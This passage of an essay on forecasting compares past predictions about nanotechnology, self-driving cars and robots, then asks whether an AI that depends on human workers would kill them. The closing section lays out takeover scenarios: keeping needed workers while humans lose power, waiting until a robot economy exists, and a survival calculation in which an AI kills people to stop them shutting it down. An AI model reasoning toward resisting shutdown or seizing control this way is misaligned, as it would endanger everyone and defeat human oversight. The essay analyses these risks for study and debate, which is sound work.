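Early forecasts of nanotechnology did badly. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected it no later than 2010 and thought it would probably cause human extinction. The Nanofactory Collaboration has also missed its schedule. These failures are a reason to doubt confident dates. But the forecasts came from a few enthusiasts, so we can learn little from them about how long a well-funded effort would take.

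Self-driving cars are a better test, because large companies spent billions of dollars on them. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, with a small number of cars and an employee in each.

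Sceptics were also wrong about self-driving cars, which were demonstrated sooner than they expected. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something too complicated to program. Six years later, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with only occasional human control. Widespread use still came later than enthusiasts expected.

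Brooks, the roboticist, argues that making something work at scale is far harder than making it work for a few dozen customers. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving, calls the slow improvement in reliability a "march of nines". In an interview quoted in ctoth's *Andrej Karpathy*, an online discussion thread, he says that each added nine, such as going from 90 to 99 per cent or from 99 to 99.9, takes about the same amount of work. He thinks Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would need another five to seven and a half years to reach 99.99 per cent.

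Brin's five years became eight, and the same proportional delay would turn Cotra's ten years into sixteen. On a stricter reading, Brin promised that self-driving cars would be available in most places, and they still weren't fourteen years later. That is already 2.8 times his estimate, and the same ratio would turn Cotra's ten years into at least 28. Both results are well after her date but well before Lee's median. One technology is a very small sample, though, and a car needs far fewer skills than an economy without people.

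Robots that handle objects have also arrived later than experts expected. In a 2016 survey, the median AI researcher thought a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker in about six years. If Erdil is right about 2027, that forecast was about five years too early. Sarah Constantin, however, was too pessimistic about robots. She says in *Rethinking AI* that she had thought AI-trained industrial robots weren't going to happen, but has changed her mind. She still believes hardware engineering needs experiments, because papers and manuals leave out too much for an AI to build something new that works the first time.

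Forecasts of AI software, by contrast, have mostly been too cautious. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. It finds that superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had scored 94 per cent.

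This record doesn't apply directly to robots, because a mathematics program can attempt a problem thousands of times in a day without wearing anything out, and its developers can send a better version to every user at once. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and total economic output so far. But the old forecasts about robots and cars date from before AI could do much of the engineering. If Cotra is right that AI will soon do most of it, physical progress could be faster than the earlier record suggests.

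A missed deadline is also weak evidence that the predicted event will never happen. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that machines with superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years (Telling the Future, *Is This the Singularity?*). His deadline passed in 2023, but the prediction looks much less foolish now than it did for most of that time.

### Would an AI kill the people it needs?

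If Lee is right, AI systems may depend on people for decades after becoming able to kill them. AI Impacts argues that this dependence ought to deter AI systems from killing everyone, because in a world like ours, an AI with long-term goals would destroy its own means of achieving them by doing so. AI Impacts was responding to Yudkowsky's remark that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone falling over dead within the same second.

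Better robots would reduce this risk to the AI but not remove it. AI Impacts points out that most people have good hands and still find it hard to learn a trade. The AI would still have to test its skills in advance, and people might notice.

The argument doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's scenario if molecular manufacturing works as he expects, because the AI could test its self-copying machines in a small laboratory, which would attract much less attention than building a chip industry. Without technology of this kind, the AI would have to keep the old supply chain running, which makes the argument much harder to answer.

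The AI could keep the people it needs. Winning over so many specialists one by one would be hard, but an AI that already controlled governments might not have to, because most people would probably keep going to work if they were still paid. The AI's dependence on those workers would then protect them from being killed, but everyone could still lose power. The AI could also wait, as in one ending of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, where AI systems build a vast robot economy with human permission and kill people only in 2030, when they no longer need them.

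An AI might also kill people because it expected to lose more by leaving them alive. Suppose it thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of surviving without people. If it has a 95 per cent chance of surviving alongside them, killing them would greatly reduce its chances. But if they are about to shut it down and it has only a 5 per cent chance of stopping them peacefully, killing them would quadruple its chances. An AI's dependence on people therefore deters it less the harder they try to shut it down.

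An AI might also misjudge its chances of managing without people. The model that ran Anthropic's office shop promised to deliver goods in person, although it had no body. An AI able to kill everyone would presumably understand its own abilities better than that, but it could still overlook some detail of chip making that nobody had written down. The risk also grows with the number of AI systems able to kill everyone. If ten such systems each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that they could manage alone, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one did.

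Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources or kill everyone, though it acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide. An AI could also have a goal that it expected to complete before the power failed, such as carrying out an attack that someone had ordered. It would then need the machines to last only a few days.
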